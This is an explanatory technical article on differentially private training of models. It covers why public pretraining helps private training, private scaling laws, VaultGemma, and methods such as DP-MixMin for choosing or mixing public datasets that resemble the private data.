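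Choosing from many options is a known weakness of differential privacy. Suppose we want to find the k coins out of d that are most likely to land heads. The number of flips needed per coin grows with log d regardless of k without privacy, but with √k · log d with privacy, so privately picking 100 coins takes about ten times as many flips per coin as picking one. Ganesh and colleagues cite earlier work that turns this problem into a loss landscape with one basin per coin, which suggests that finding a good basin can be just as hard.

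### A task where each kind of data fails alone

Ganesh and colleagues also prove that, for one specially built task, p public examples and p² private examples succeed together although neither set succeeds alone. The model has to estimate the average of a long list of numbers. The first p⁴ numbers form one block and the last p form another. The loss is

loss = loss₁ + p · q · loss₂,

where loss₁ depends on the first block and loss₂ on the second. The factor q works as a switch. It is 0 while the estimate of the first block is far from the right region, and it rises to 1 inside that region. Until then, the model gets no gradient for the second block at all, so it has to solve the first block before it can start on the second.

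The proof uses standard results on estimating averages. Without privacy, estimating d averages from n examples gives an error of about 1/n, regardless of d. With privacy at ε = 1, the error is about d/n² + 1/n. The table shows what this means for p = 100, leaving out constant factors.

| Block | Numbers to estimate | Error with 100 public examples | Error with 10,000 private examples |
|---|---|---|---|
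| First | 100 million | 0.01 | 1 |
| Second (times p) | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

An error of 1 counts as failure here. Training on only the private examples fails on the first block because the block is so long, and training on only the public examples fails on the second because there are too few of them. Training on the public examples first and then privately on the private ones reduces both errors to about 0.01. The second block has a much smaller scale than the first, so the private steps barely change what the model has already learned.

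The theorem doesn't rule out using only one kind of data if the developer has enough of it. Public data alone would be enough with p² examples (10,000 here), and Ganesh and colleagues say that private data alone would be enough with p⁵ (10 billion). Their own error formula seems to require far fewer private examples, since p⁴/n² falls to 1/p when n is p^2.5, or 100,000. If so, the 100 public examples would replace about 90,000 private ones. This still fits the reading that Ganesh and colleagues recommend, that a little public data can greatly reduce the private data needed.

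In a second version of the theorem, the public data differs from the private data. The public examples can be all zeros in the second block, so no amount of public data is enough alone. But they must still be exactly right about the first block, and web text isn't guaranteed to be right about whatever a real model learns first.

Ganesh and colleagues also prove a version in which the loss is a simple bowl and the parameters must stay within fixed limits, so public data can be this valuable even when there are no separate basins to choose from. The theorem supports starting with public data, but it gives weaker support to the idea that basins are the reason it helps.

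### Testing the order on images and speech

The most direct test used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Ganesh and colleagues treated 2,000 of the photographs as public and 58,000 as private. (This adds up to the whole collection, including the 10,000 photographs that researchers normally keep for testing, so the description probably contains a mistake.) They trained a small image network for 60 epochs, or passes through the data, on the private photographs and 200 on the public ones, varying how many of the public epochs came before private training and how many came after.

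Accuracy was highest when all 200 public epochs came first, though most of the benefit came from the first 100 or so. Ganesh and colleagues found the same ordering when they used 20,000 public photographs from a different collection, CINIC-10, and allowed 30 public epochs.

Another possible explanation is that a network that ends its training with many passes through 2,000 photographs overfits to them and loses some of what it learned from the other 58,000. Public training at the end could then do badly even if noise were equally harmful at every stage.

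A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses no public data. Ganesh and colleagues trained privately on CIFAR-10 and used less noise in either the first epoch or the last, keeping the total budget the same.

| Total ε | Less noise in first epoch | Less noise in last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7% ± 0.3 | 46.3% ± 0.3 |
| 3 | 49.6% ± 0.6 | 48.0% ± 0.5 |
| 8 | 54.0% ± 0.8 | 52.0% ± 0.9 |

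Less noise at the start was better, as the hypothesis predicts, but by at most two points, and at ε = 1 the difference is within the margin of error. On convex problems, which have only one basin, earlier research found that it's better to reduce noise at the end.

Public pretraining has a larger effect than using public data during private training. Ganesh and colleagues cite an earlier study that reached 64.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 with private training alone. Treating 4% of the training images as public and pretraining on them added 7.1 percentage points. Several other techniques, including the use of public images during private training, together added another 2.8.

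Ganesh and colleagues trained three copies of a speech recognition model on LibriSpeech, a collection of English recordings. They trained the reference copy without privacy on all the recordings for 100,000 steps. They trained the second privately on 90% of the recordings for 20,000 steps. They trained the third without privacy on the other 10% for 10,000 steps, then privately on the 90% for 1,000 steps. Both private runs had ε = 9.8.

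After training, the parameters of the third copy, which had a public start, were at a distance of 671 from those of the reference copy, compared with 1,738 for the copy trained only privately. Ganesh and colleagues also measured the loss at points between the models. It rose and then fell between the reference copy and the copy trained only privately, but not between the reference copy and the third copy. They conclude that the public stage had put the model in the right basin.

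The distances are less convincing than they look because the copy trained only privately took 20 times as many noisy steps, and noise alone moves a model away from where it would otherwise go. Hills in the loss also often separate networks that start from different random weights, even when they train without noise. Comparing the reference copy with a second non-private model trained from a different random start would show how unusual a distance of 1,738 is.

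### How noise slows each training step

In *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain the same pattern differently. They calculate how much one step of DP-SGD should reduce the loss, and attribute the slowdown to a single term.

Let w be the model's parameters, L(w) the expected loss on new data, η the learning rate and g the noisy gradient. One step changes the parameters from w to w − ηg. For a small step, the reduction in loss is approximately

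L(w) − L(w − ηg) ≈ η Gᵀg − ½ η² gᵀHg.

G is the true gradient, which an unlimited supply of examples would give. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The first part of the formula is the reduction in loss from moving downhill, and the part with H is how much of that reduction is undone by overshooting where the loss curves upward.

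The noisy gradient differs from G in three ways. Clipping multiplies it by an average factor c. It comes from a batch of only B examples, whose individual gradients vary around G with covariance V. And DP-SGD adds noise with multiplier σ, which contributes a variance of σ²/B² in every direction when the clipping limit is 1. The expected reduction in loss is then

η c |G|² − ½ η² [c² GᵀHG + c² tr(HV)/B + σ² tr(H)/B²].

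Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so tr(H) is the total curvature over all directions. With the best possible learning rate, the reduction in loss per example is

|G|⁴ / (2 [B · GᵀHG + tr(HV) + σ² tr(H)/(Bc²)]).

Bu and colleagues call the last term, σ² tr(H)/(Bc²), the decelerator. Without noise, it disappears even if the developer still clips the gradients. The true gradient points in only one direction, but noise pushes the model in every direction, so the term contains the total curvature, tr(H).

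A larger batch makes the decelerator smaller, but it also makes B · GᵀHG larger. Beyond a certain batch size, extra examples mostly confirm the update direction, and the developer could have used them for more steps instead. Bu and colleagues illustrate this with round numbers: σ² = 0.25, GᵀHG = 100, tr(HV) = 20,000, and tr(H)/c² = 200 million in pretraining but only 2 million in fine-tuning. The table shows the results for several batch sizes, where a smaller total means faster progress per example.

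| Stage and batch size | B · GᵀHG | tr(HV) | Decelerator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 100 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 500,000 | 530,000 |
| Pretraining, 707 | 70,700 | 20,000 | 70,700 | 161,400 |
| Pretraining, 5,000 | 500,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 530,000 |
| Fine-tuning, 100 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 35,000 |

Without noise, a batch of 100 would give a total of 30,000. Private fine-tuning therefore needs about 17% more examples for the same progress, while private pretraining needs more than five times as many even at its best batch size of 707. That best size is

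B* = √(σ² tr(H) / (c² GᵀHG)).

The table keeps σ fixed, but under a fixed privacy budget σ rises with the batch size B. If it rises with the square root of B, as it does over a wide range in fine-tuning, then σ²/B stays the same and a larger batch doesn't reduce the decelerator. On very large datasets σ rises more slowly, so a larger batch shrinks the decelerator.

Bu and colleagues measured the total curvature while training an image model on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. When the model started from random weights, curvature rose steeply in the first five epochs, stayed high until about epoch 40 and then fell. In fine-tuning, it fell quickly from the start. Training on public data first can take the model through the period of high curvature without added noise.

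This account and the two-phase hypothesis both support starting with public data, but they differ somewhat on when noise does the most harm. Ganesh and colleagues expect the most harm at the very start, while the model is settling into a basin. In the measurements of Bu and colleagues, private training progressed well at first and slowed only after curvature had risen. If Bu and colleagues are right, a very short public stage could end just as noise becomes most harmful.

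The formula describes single training steps, not a whole run. It also assumes the best possible learning rate, which a developer can't know and couldn't calculate from private data without using some of the privacy budget. Finally, it assumes that clipping shrinks every gradient by the same factor. Bu and colleagues checked this last assumption by training with clipping but no noise, and progress was about as fast as in ordinary training.

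### Starting public and switching to private

If public and private examples come from the same distribution, the formula suggests using both at every step, with more weight on the public gradient when the decelerator is large. Bu and colleagues chose a simpler method because mixing the two is hard to run on many machines at once. Their method, DP continual pretraining, first trains the model only on public data, then switches to only private data, using DP-SGD or a private version of another optimizer.

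The developer can switch from public to private data when the loss on held-out public data stops improving, or when the best private batch size B* has fallen to a moderate level. Neither rule uses any privacy budget if the developer calculates it from public data alone. The switch can disrupt optimizers like Adam, which keep a running average of past gradients, because private gradients can have a very different scale from public ones. When Bu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, resetting the average to zero gave the best results, and performance dropped after the switch with every other approach they tried.

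Their main experiment used ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. They treated the 1.3 million images in ImageNet-1k as public and those in ImageNet-11k as private. ImageNet-11k is a cleaned version of the full ImageNet-21k, and it has about 11 million images in roughly 11,000 classes. They first trained an image model with 86 million parameters on the public images without their labels, using a method called DINO, and then trained it privately to classify the private images.

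The model identified the right class out of 11,000 for 41.5% of images at ε = 8 and 39.8% at ε = 2. The best models trained without differential privacy reach about 47%. ImageNet-1k is a subset of ImageNet-21k, so the public images were very similar to the private ones, probably more similar than public data would be in a real project.

Bu and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained model on other image tasks to test whether it had learned anything useful in the private stage. The table compares it with DINO, which had only the public stage, and with MIIL, which was trained on the same two datasets without privacy. The last two columns show results for private fine-tuning.

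| Pretraining | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 | CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | Food-101, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public stage only (DINO) | 88.2% | 85.2% | 84.7% | 77.2% |
| Public, then private at ε = 2 | 88.8% | 84.8% | 83.1% | 75.5% |
| Public, then private at ε = 8 | 90.2% | 86.5% | 85.0% | 78.4% |
| No privacy (MIIL) | 91.4% | 87.2% | 90.9% | 84.5% |

DINO is the baseline that doesn't use the private data. At ε = 8, private pretraining beat DINO in every column, though sometimes only slightly. At ε = 2, private pretraining on 11 million additional images made the model worse in three of the four columns. MIIL was much better for later private fine-tuning, but it also processed twice as many images, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

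The private stage helped far more when the new task had few examples. With ten images per class on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 47.3% for DINO to 64.7% with a private stage at ε = 2 and 65.3% at ε = 8. This makes sense, because a model fine-tuned on little data depends more on its pretraining.

On iNaturalist 2021, a collection of species photographs, Bu and colleagues' model scored 11.0 points higher than ViP, an earlier privately trained image model, when both had only the last layer retrained. Their headline comparison, 60.0% and a lead of 21.9 points, is less fair because they retrained all the weights of their own model and only the last layer of ViP.

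The widely quoted figure of 10% public data for this result is the share of distinct images, and the model went through the public ones many times. Counting repeats, about 0.3 billion of the 0.7 billion images it processed were public, or more than 40%. A developer with little public data may still need to do a large part of the training on it.

### Evidence from text

Bu and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on computer code. They trained the smallest GPT-2 from random weights on about 600,000 samples of Python code from the CodeParrot dataset, at ε = 8. The runs used different shares of public data, with up to one public epoch followed by three private ones. This is the only experiment in which they varied the public share, and they present the results as learning curves without giving numbers, so it doesn't establish a minimum public share for language models.

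They also compared the effects of clipping and noise on a larger GPT-2. When the model trained on code from random weights, clipping alone made little difference, but noise slowed training considerably. Noise did much less harm when a pretrained copy learned the E2E task at ε = 1. This matches their image results and suggests the decelerator matters for language models too.

Ramesh and colleagues provide more evidence that the starting point matters. In their experiment with invented facts, they trained the pretrained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. At the extremely loose budget of ε = 1,311, the random-weight copy had to see a fact 30 times per pass to learn it. The figure for the pretrained model is unclear because the paper gives it as 7 in one place and 30 in another. With more noise, the random-weight copy learned no facts, while the pretrained model could still learn some at ε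 = 30.

This experiment and the E2E comparison of pretrained and random weights both compare full public pretraining with none, so neither shows what happens when only a small share of the pretraining data is public. Wang and colleagues tested the timing of public training in federated learning by placing a public stage between two private ones, but their models had already been trained on public data.

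Methods that work on images may also transfer poorly to text. For example, Bu and colleagues trained only the last layer for the first ten epochs of private training on ImageNet. They note that training only the last layer works reasonably well for images but badly for language. On E2E, a private GPT-2 trained this way scored about 26 BLEU, compared with 63 when all its weights were trained.

### How private pretraining scales

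If a developer has no usable public data, all of pretraining has to be private. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how large a model to train in that case and how long to train it. Scaling laws are formulas fitted to many small training runs that predict the loss of larger ones. They ordinarily depend on the size of the model and the amount of computation, but for private training they also depend on the number of people in the dataset and the privacy budget.

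McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models, which are close relatives of RoBERTa, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters. They trained with 18 different levels of noise and also without noise, keeping the batch size at 1,024. They then calculated which combinations of privacy budget, dataset size and batch size would produce each level of noise. This approach saved much computation, but it assumes that batch size affects the loss mainly through the ratio of noise to batch size, σ/B. They expect the approach to underestimate the benefit of large batches.

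The best private models were much smaller than ordinary ones. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters with privacy and 10 billion without. Private training uses the rest of the computation for larger batches and more steps. Ordinary training works best with about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, counting repeats, while private training at ε between 1 and 10 typically needs between 1,000 and 100,000.

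More computation also eventually stops helping. With text from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss hardly improved beyond about 10²⁰ operations, where the best model had 114 million parameters. To go further, a developer needs data from more people or a looser privacy budget. Loosening the budget helps less than might be expected, however. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters was closer to the ratio at ε = 1 than to the ratio for ordinary training.

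Ignoring these differences can waste a lot of computation. McKenna and colleagues compared several ways to use 10¹⁹ operations to train on text from 10 million people. A 335-million-parameter model, close to what ordinary scaling laws recommend, did very badly at most privacy budgets. A well-chosen private setup needed only a fifth of the computation to match the best of the standard setups they tried.

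They estimated that a developer could train a billion-parameter model with text from a billion people, ε of about 10 and roughly 10²³ operations. They did not study models that start from public weights, so their results don't show how much training on public data first would reduce these requirements.

### VaultGemma

VaultGemma, which Google released later in 2025, is a model of that size and was then the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its developers' report, *VaultGemma* (2025), argues that private fine-tuning gives a false sense of security because a model may already have memorized sensitive text in ordinary pretraining. Private fine-tuning doesn't remove that text. The same objection applies to any first stage of training on public data that contains personal information.

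The model learned from the 13-trillion-token dataset that Google assembled for Gemma 2, mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, in batches averaging about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. In total, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through the data and 53,000 tokens per parameter. The developers chose short sequences to save computation, which let them use larger batches.

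These batches make the noise small. The noise multiplier was 0.614, so by the earlier formula the noise in each averaged gradient was only about 4% as long as the largest possible signal. With a batch of 1,000, it would have been about 19 times as long. But the real gradients are much shorter than the maximum, so the noise still mattered.

The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each 1,024-token sequence. The dataset contains about 13 billion sequences, far more than the billion people in the estimate by McKenna and colleagues. This helps explain how VaultGemma could use a smaller ε. But, as with the Enron emails, the guarantee weakens when one person or document accounts for many records. A long document can fill several sequences, and some documents appear up to seven times in the training data, where each copy counts separately.

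VaultGemma's developers refined the earlier scaling laws before the final run. For each setup, they trained seven models with different learning rates, fitted a curve to the results and took the rate at its lowest point as the best. They also trained models for five different lengths to predict how the loss would fall over a longer run. The predicted loss for VaultGemma was within 1% of the loss it reached.

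The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a newer model of the same size trained without privacy, and with the largest GPT-2, from 2019. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, SIQA covers everyday social situations, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge. Random guessing would score about 25% on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag and 33% on SIQA.

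| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | SIQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1B | 51.8% | 39.1% | 46.2% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 71.3% | 61.0% | 49.3% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 51.1% | 47.9% | – | 6.0% |

The developers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. This seems fair on ARC-Easy but generous on HellaSwag, where VaultGemma scores almost nine points below GPT-2. The largest gap with Gemma 3 is on TriviaQA, which is consistent with evidence that models learn facts especially poorly in private training. Gemma 3's newer training method may also explain some of the gap.

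VaultGemma learned some recent facts. When Ramesh and colleagues had models write Wikipedia articles about AI, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims passed an automatic check, compared with 27.7% for the much older GPT-2. Gemma 3 reached 51.9%, and Gemma 2, which used the same data mixture as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters, reached 49.4%. Pretraining first on public data might narrow these gaps. VaultGemma had no such stage, so it can serve only as a baseline for testing this.

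VaultGemma's developers also tested how much of its training text it had memorized. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. They found no memorized passages, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without privacy protections had reproduced some.

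## Choosing public text that resembles the private text

The experiments so far mostly treated the public data as fixed. Developers can usually choose from many public datasets, or from millions of passages within one, and a better choice can improve the final model more than the private training that follows.

Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Customizing Prefinetuning to Better Match User Data in Federated Learning*, showed this with DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of the smallest GPT-2. They first trained it on 150,000 public sentences from Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, then fine-tuned it at ε = 1.26 on other Stack Overflow posts, which stood in for private data.

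| Stack Overflow share of the public text | 10% | 40% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity before private fine-tuning | 56.18 | 44.01 | 39.35 | 36.88 |
| Perplexity after private fine-tuning | 52.77 | 42.47 | 38.52 | 36.33 |

Private fine-tuning lowered perplexity by at most 3.4 points, while better public text lowered the final perplexity by 16.4. The 100% column shows an ideal case, since few developers can find public text from the same source as their private text.

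Unsuitable public data can make a privately trained model worse. In *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance*, Gu, Kamath and Wu (2023) used public images to guide private training on chest X-rays. They measured AUC, here the probability that the model ranks an X-ray showing a disease above one that doesn't. AUC was 64.9% with no public data, 66.6% with another collection of chest X-rays, and 48.8%, no better than guessing, with CIFAR-100's photographs of everyday objects. The harm depends on how the developer uses the data. When Gu and colleagues used the same photographs for extra public pretraining instead, AUC fell by at most half a percentage point.

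Public data can also help when it isn't very similar to the private data. *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* covers three tasks whose data differed greatly from the pretraining data. Neither the public model alone nor private training from scratch gave usable results, but private training that started from the public model's features did better.

### How the choice can leak private information

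A program that selects public text for its resemblance to the private text has to read the private text, so its selection can reveal what the private text contains. Suppose a clinic pretrains its model on articles about a rare tropical disease only if its patients' notes mention that disease. Anyone who learns that the clinic used those articles can infer that at least one patient's notes mention the disease.

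Chen and colleagues measured this kind of leak in DP-MixMin, their method for giving each public dataset a weight. With 14 public X-ray datasets, the method released only 14 numbers that depended on the private X-rays. They calculated the weights thousands of times, with and without one particular X-ray, and estimated how well an attacker could tell the two cases apart. Without noise, the weights for hernia, the rarest condition, implied an ε of at least 4.9 in one test, which means some outcomes were roughly 140 times as likely with the X-ray as without it. For several common conditions, the leak was small or undetectable. With enough noise for a guarantee of ε = 1, the test detected no leakage of real X-rays.

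Researchers often leave the privacy loss from this selection out of their accounting. Gu and colleagues compare it to the loss from ordinary tuning, which they consider minimal. That position is easier to defend for a choice among four datasets, which reveals at most two bits, than for 14 precise weights. If the selection is made privately and counted in the privacy budget, pretraining on the selected text causes no further privacy loss.

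### Ranking single passages

In *Selective Pre-training for Private Fine-tuning*, Yu, Gopi and colleagues (2023) select individual passages from a large public collection to pretrain small models for email programs and word processors, which have to suggest text almost instantly. A small model can't make use of everything in a large collection. Their 21-million-parameter model did as well after pretraining on a random 15% of OpenWebText, about 4 billion tokens of web text, as after pretraining on all of it. It therefore makes sense to use the model's limited capacity on text that resembles the private data.

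Their private data was the Enron emails, cut into about 70,000 sequences of 256 tokens. They first trained a classifier with differential privacy to tell these sequences from web text, using five random OpenWebText sequences as counterexamples for each email sequence. The counterexamples also save privacy budget, because they make the training set six times as large, so each email sequence is only a sixth as likely to enter a given batch.

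The classifier then scored all of OpenWebText, and Yu and colleagues kept the two million sequences that it rated most similar to the emails. They pretrained a new model on those sequences and fine-tuned it on the emails with differential privacy.

Selection used very little of the privacy budget. The classifier reached an F1 of 98.5% and on its own would have used ε = 0.7. To keep the total at ε = 7.3, Yu and colleagues only had to raise the noise multiplier in fine-tuning from 1.00 to 1.03. The table compares next-word accuracy on held-out emails after pretraining on the selected text and after pretraining on a random subset of the same size.

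| Model parameters | Random web text | Selected web text |
|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 32.8% | 33.8% |
| 45 million | 35.0% | 36.1% |
| 82 million | 36.5% | 37.5% |
| 124 million | 37.2% | 38.4% |
| 355 million | 38.4% | 39.4% |

The gain was only about one percentage point at every model size, but it let the 82-million-parameter model slightly outperform a model 50% larger that had been pretrained on randomly chosen text. All the private models also did better than the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was not trained on the emails.

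Selection helped more when the private text was less similar to the public collection. Yu and colleagues also pretrained small BERT models on passages chosen from Wikipedia and books, then fine-tuned them at ε = 4. On film reviews (SST-2), selection beat pretraining on the whole collection by 4.6 points for a 5-million-parameter model and 3.7 points for a 44-million-parameter model. On MNLI, the gains were 1.4 and 1.8 points. The film reviews shared less vocabulary with the public collection. Of their 100 most common nouns, 25 were also among the collection's 100 most common, compared with 44 for MNLI.

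Without differential privacy, selection made less difference. Noise-free fine-tuning can presumably correct more of a poor start.

Researchers disagree about whether selection still helps at 355 million parameters. Chen and colleagues argue that the benefit is no longer apparent at that size, because a model pretrained on the selected text reached the same perplexity as one pretrained on all of OpenWebText. The table above shows a one-point gain at that size, but over a random subset as large as the selected text. These results can both be true, since a larger model benefits more from varied text and the full collection is several times larger than either subset.

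The relevant comparison depends on how much text a developer can process. Yu and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, enough to go through the selected sequences about six times. Selection therefore saved no pretraining computation, and a developer with a 355-million-parameter model could have skipped it and used all of OpenWebText. But modern web collections are often too large to process in full, so a developer has to use either a random part or a selected part. Selection still helped compared with random choice.

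The privacy guarantee in these experiments covers individual 256-token sequences, not people. Yu and colleagues report that a privately trained text prediction model built with this method is now used in many applications. In federated learning, a partly trained model can replace a separate classifier in helping to choose the public text.

### Comparing whole datasets

A developer choosing among a few public datasets can compare how their examples would change the model, as Gu and colleagues do. During training, most gradients lie close to a small number of directions, even in a model with millions of parameters. If public examples push the model in similar directions to private ones, training on them is more likely to help.

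Their measure, called gradient subspace distance, needs one batch of images from each dataset. A program gives the images random labels and computes each image's gradient on the same model. For each dataset, it then finds the k directions that account for most of the variation in the gradients. Finally, it calculates the angles θ₁, …, θ_k between the two sets of directions and combines them:

distance = √(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_k).

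The distance is zero if the two sets span the same space, and largest if they are perpendicular.

In the chest X-ray experiment, the closer a public dataset was to the private data, the more accurate the model was, and CIFAR-100 was the furthest away. The training method splits each private gradient into a part along the public directions and a remainder, then clips and adds noise to each part separately. If the public directions are wrong, most of the useful signal ends up in the remainder, where the noise covers far more directions. This probably explains how using unrelated photographs could make the model worse than using no public data.

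Calculating the distance for a large model takes a lot of computation, so Gu and colleagues also tried a network with only about 30,000 parameters. It usually ranked the datasets in the same order as the larger models. One exception was for private images of skin lesions, where the small network ranked CIFAR-100 as closer than chest X-rays, but one of the larger models did better with the X-rays.

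All these experiments calculated the distance without privacy. Gu and colleagues describe a private version but do not test it. The accuracy guarantee they prove for it requires the number of private examples to grow in proportion to the number of parameters, which would be a serious obstacle for a language model.

Chen and colleagues also object that the distance can't distinguish datasets that contain the same images with different labels, as theirs did, because it uses random labels. That rules the method out for their X-ray experiments, but it matters less for language models, since two text datasets normally contain different text. A larger limitation is that Gu and colleagues tested the distance only on images, so it isn't clear how well it would work for text.

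### Comparing datasets in federated learning

In federated learning, the server can't itself compute gradients on a batch of private examples. Hou and colleagues therefore have it collect a short statistical summary of the clients' text. They intended this method for prefinetuning, their name for an extra stage of public training between general pretraining and federated fine-tuning.

Each client uses ALBERT, a small public model, to turn its sentences into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for sentences with similar meanings. The clients clip the embeddings, add noise and use secure aggregation, so the server sees only the average. The server sends this average back to the clients, which then compute a noisy covariance matrix in the same way. This matrix describes how the embeddings spread around the average.

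The server calculates the same two quantities for each public dataset. If m₁ and C₁ are the average and covariance of the public embeddings, and m₂ and C₂ those of the private ones, then

distance = |m₁ − m₂|² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½).

This is the Fréchet distance, which researchers often use to compare generated images with real ones. If each embedding were a single number, the distance would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For averages of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the distance is 9 + 1 = 10.

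The clients have to provide their summary only once. The server can then compare it with any number of public datasets, including text that a language model writes for the purpose, without further privacy loss.

In one test, Hou and colleagues used Reddit comments as the private data and chose between Stack Overflow and Wikipedia as the public data. Stack Overflow was closer to the Reddit comments, with a distance of 678 compared with 878 for Wikipedia. With noise at ε = 0.6, the distances rose to 827 and 954, but Stack Overflow remained closer. Stack Overflow also gave the better model after federated fine-tuning, with a perplexity of 65.90 compared with 67.33, although this fine-tuning had no differential privacy.

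The noisy distance was precise enough to distinguish a public dataset made entirely of Stack Overflow posts from one with 1% Wikipedia text. That precision has little practical value, since the resulting models differed by only 0.04 in perplexity.

The printed algorithm seems to contain a mistake. It calculates the noise needed for the average embedding but adds that amount to each embedding before averaging. Averaging n embeddings shrinks independent noise by a factor of √n, so with 10,000 sentences the average would get only a hundredth of the required noise. If Hou and colleagues ran it this way, the average had much weaker protection than they report, and a corrected version would give less precise distances. The intended guarantee also applies to individual sentences rather than to people.

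### Learning a mixture with DP-MixMin

Private text may partly resemble several public datasets. An energy company's emails, for example, might have something in common with contracts, government reports and online chats. Chen and colleagues designed DP-MixMin to learn what share of the pretraining text should come from each source.

One way to find a good mixture is to pretrain a model on each candidate and see which model does best on the private data. The number of candidates needed can grow exponentially with the number of sources, and every test uses the private data. Chen and colleagues prove that for some problems the privacy budget for such a search must grow at least in proportion to the number of sources. Under ideal conditions, their method needs a budget that grows only with the square root of that number.

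DP-MixMin adds privacy to an earlier method from *MixMin* (Thudi, Rovers and colleagues, 2025). The earlier method lets a developer test a mixture of sources by averaging the predictions of models trained on each source, without training a new model on the mixture. If the models are perfect, this average matches what a perfect model of the mixture would predict. For example, suppose that 90% of the texts in one source begin with "Dear" and only 10% in another. Perfect models of the two sources give "Dear" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a perfect model of an equal mixture gives it the average, 0.5.

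Real models aren't perfect, so the method trains a small, cheap model on each source, called a proxy. For a private text x, let p₁(x), …, p_k(x) be the probabilities that the k proxies assign to it. The method looks for weights λ₁, …, λ_k that are never negative, add up to 1 and minimize the average over the private texts of

−log(λ₁p₁(x) + … + λ_k p_k(x)).

This objective is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The proxies also need to process each private text only once, because their probabilities don't change when the weights do.

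Thudi and colleagues found that poor proxies work surprisingly well. In some cases, the averaged proxies predicted text far worse than a model trained on the resulting mixture. Yet proxies that used 1% of the computation of a full training run led to mixtures about as good as those from proxies that used much more.

### One update of the weights

DP-MixMin starts with equal weights and improves them in small steps. For one private text, the gradient for source i is

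gᵢ = −pᵢ(x) / (λ₁p₁(x) + … + λ_k p_k(x)).

A source therefore gets a more negative gradient when its proxy assigns the text a relatively high probability. With two equally weighted sources, if the first proxy assigns a text twice the probability that the second does, the gradients are about −1.33 and −0.67.

As in DP-SGD, the algorithm clips each text's list of gradients and takes a noisy average over the texts. It then multiplies each weight by an exponential factor and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again:

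new λᵢ = λᵢ e^(−ηgᵢ) / (sum of λⱼ e^(−ηgⱼ) over all sources j),

where η is the step size and the gradients are now the noisy averages.

Suppose two sources have a weight of 0.5 each, the noisy gradients are −1 and 1, and the step size is 0.5. The first weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.824 and the second becomes 0.5 × e^−0.5 ≈ 0.303. Dividing both by their sum, 1.127, gives about 0.73 and 0.27. Only the difference between the gradients matters, so −2 and 0 would give the same weights.

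The noise does relatively little harm here because its length grows with the square root of the number of trained values. That square root is 4 for 16 weights and almost 19,000 for a model with 355 million parameters.

For user-level privacy, the algorithm clips one average gradient per person, as user-wise DP-SGD does. It computes that average from up to 15 of the person's emails in each step.

### Dividing the private data

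Chen and colleagues learn the weights on one part of the private data and fine-tune on the rest, so parallel composition lets them use the full budget for each step. A developer could instead use all the private data for both steps and divide the budget, for example ε = 0.1 for the weights and ε = 0.9 for fine-tuning. The two approaches worked about equally well in an experiment with X-rays. This makes sense because the effect of the noise depends roughly on ε times the number of examples, so noise affects learning from a tenth of the data with the full budget about as much as learning from all the data with a tenth of the budget.

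If the part set aside to learn the weights is too small, a developer would do better to give every source the same weight. Chen and colleagues compared the private weights on Enron with weights calculated without privacy protection, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. Equal weights scored 0.40. At ε = 1, weights learned from about 35 people scored 0.97, those from 12 people 0.61 and those from 6 people 0.12.

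Cosine similarity can also make the match look better than it is. On OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, weights learned from a tenth of the data at ε = 0.8 scored 0.95, even though about a third of the total weight was on the wrong sources. At ε = 1, the error almost disappeared. A change in noise this small shouldn't cause such a sudden improvement, so the runs may have differed in some other way.

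### Results on text

The public text came from 16 parts of the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. For each part, Chen and colleagues trained a proxy model, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, on about 45 million tokens. The 16 proxies together took about 3.5% of the computation needed to pretrain the final model, by the usual estimate that computation is proportional to parameters times tokens.

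The final model was a GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, trained from random weights on 7.1 billion tokens of the learned mixture and then fine-tuned privately. The private datasets were about 80,000 Enron emails from 148 people, with user-level privacy, and 50,000 OpenWebMath documents, with example-level privacy. DP-MixMin used 30% of the Enron data and 10% of the OpenWebMath data to learn the mixture weights. The table shows test perplexities.

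| Private data | ε | DP-MixMin | Equal weights | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 1 | 16.78 | 19.88 | 20.46 |
| Enron | 2 | 16.44 | 19.18 | 19.72 |
| Enron | 5 | 15.71 | 18.24 | 18.72 |
| OpenWebMath | 1 | 12.22 | 14.05 | – |
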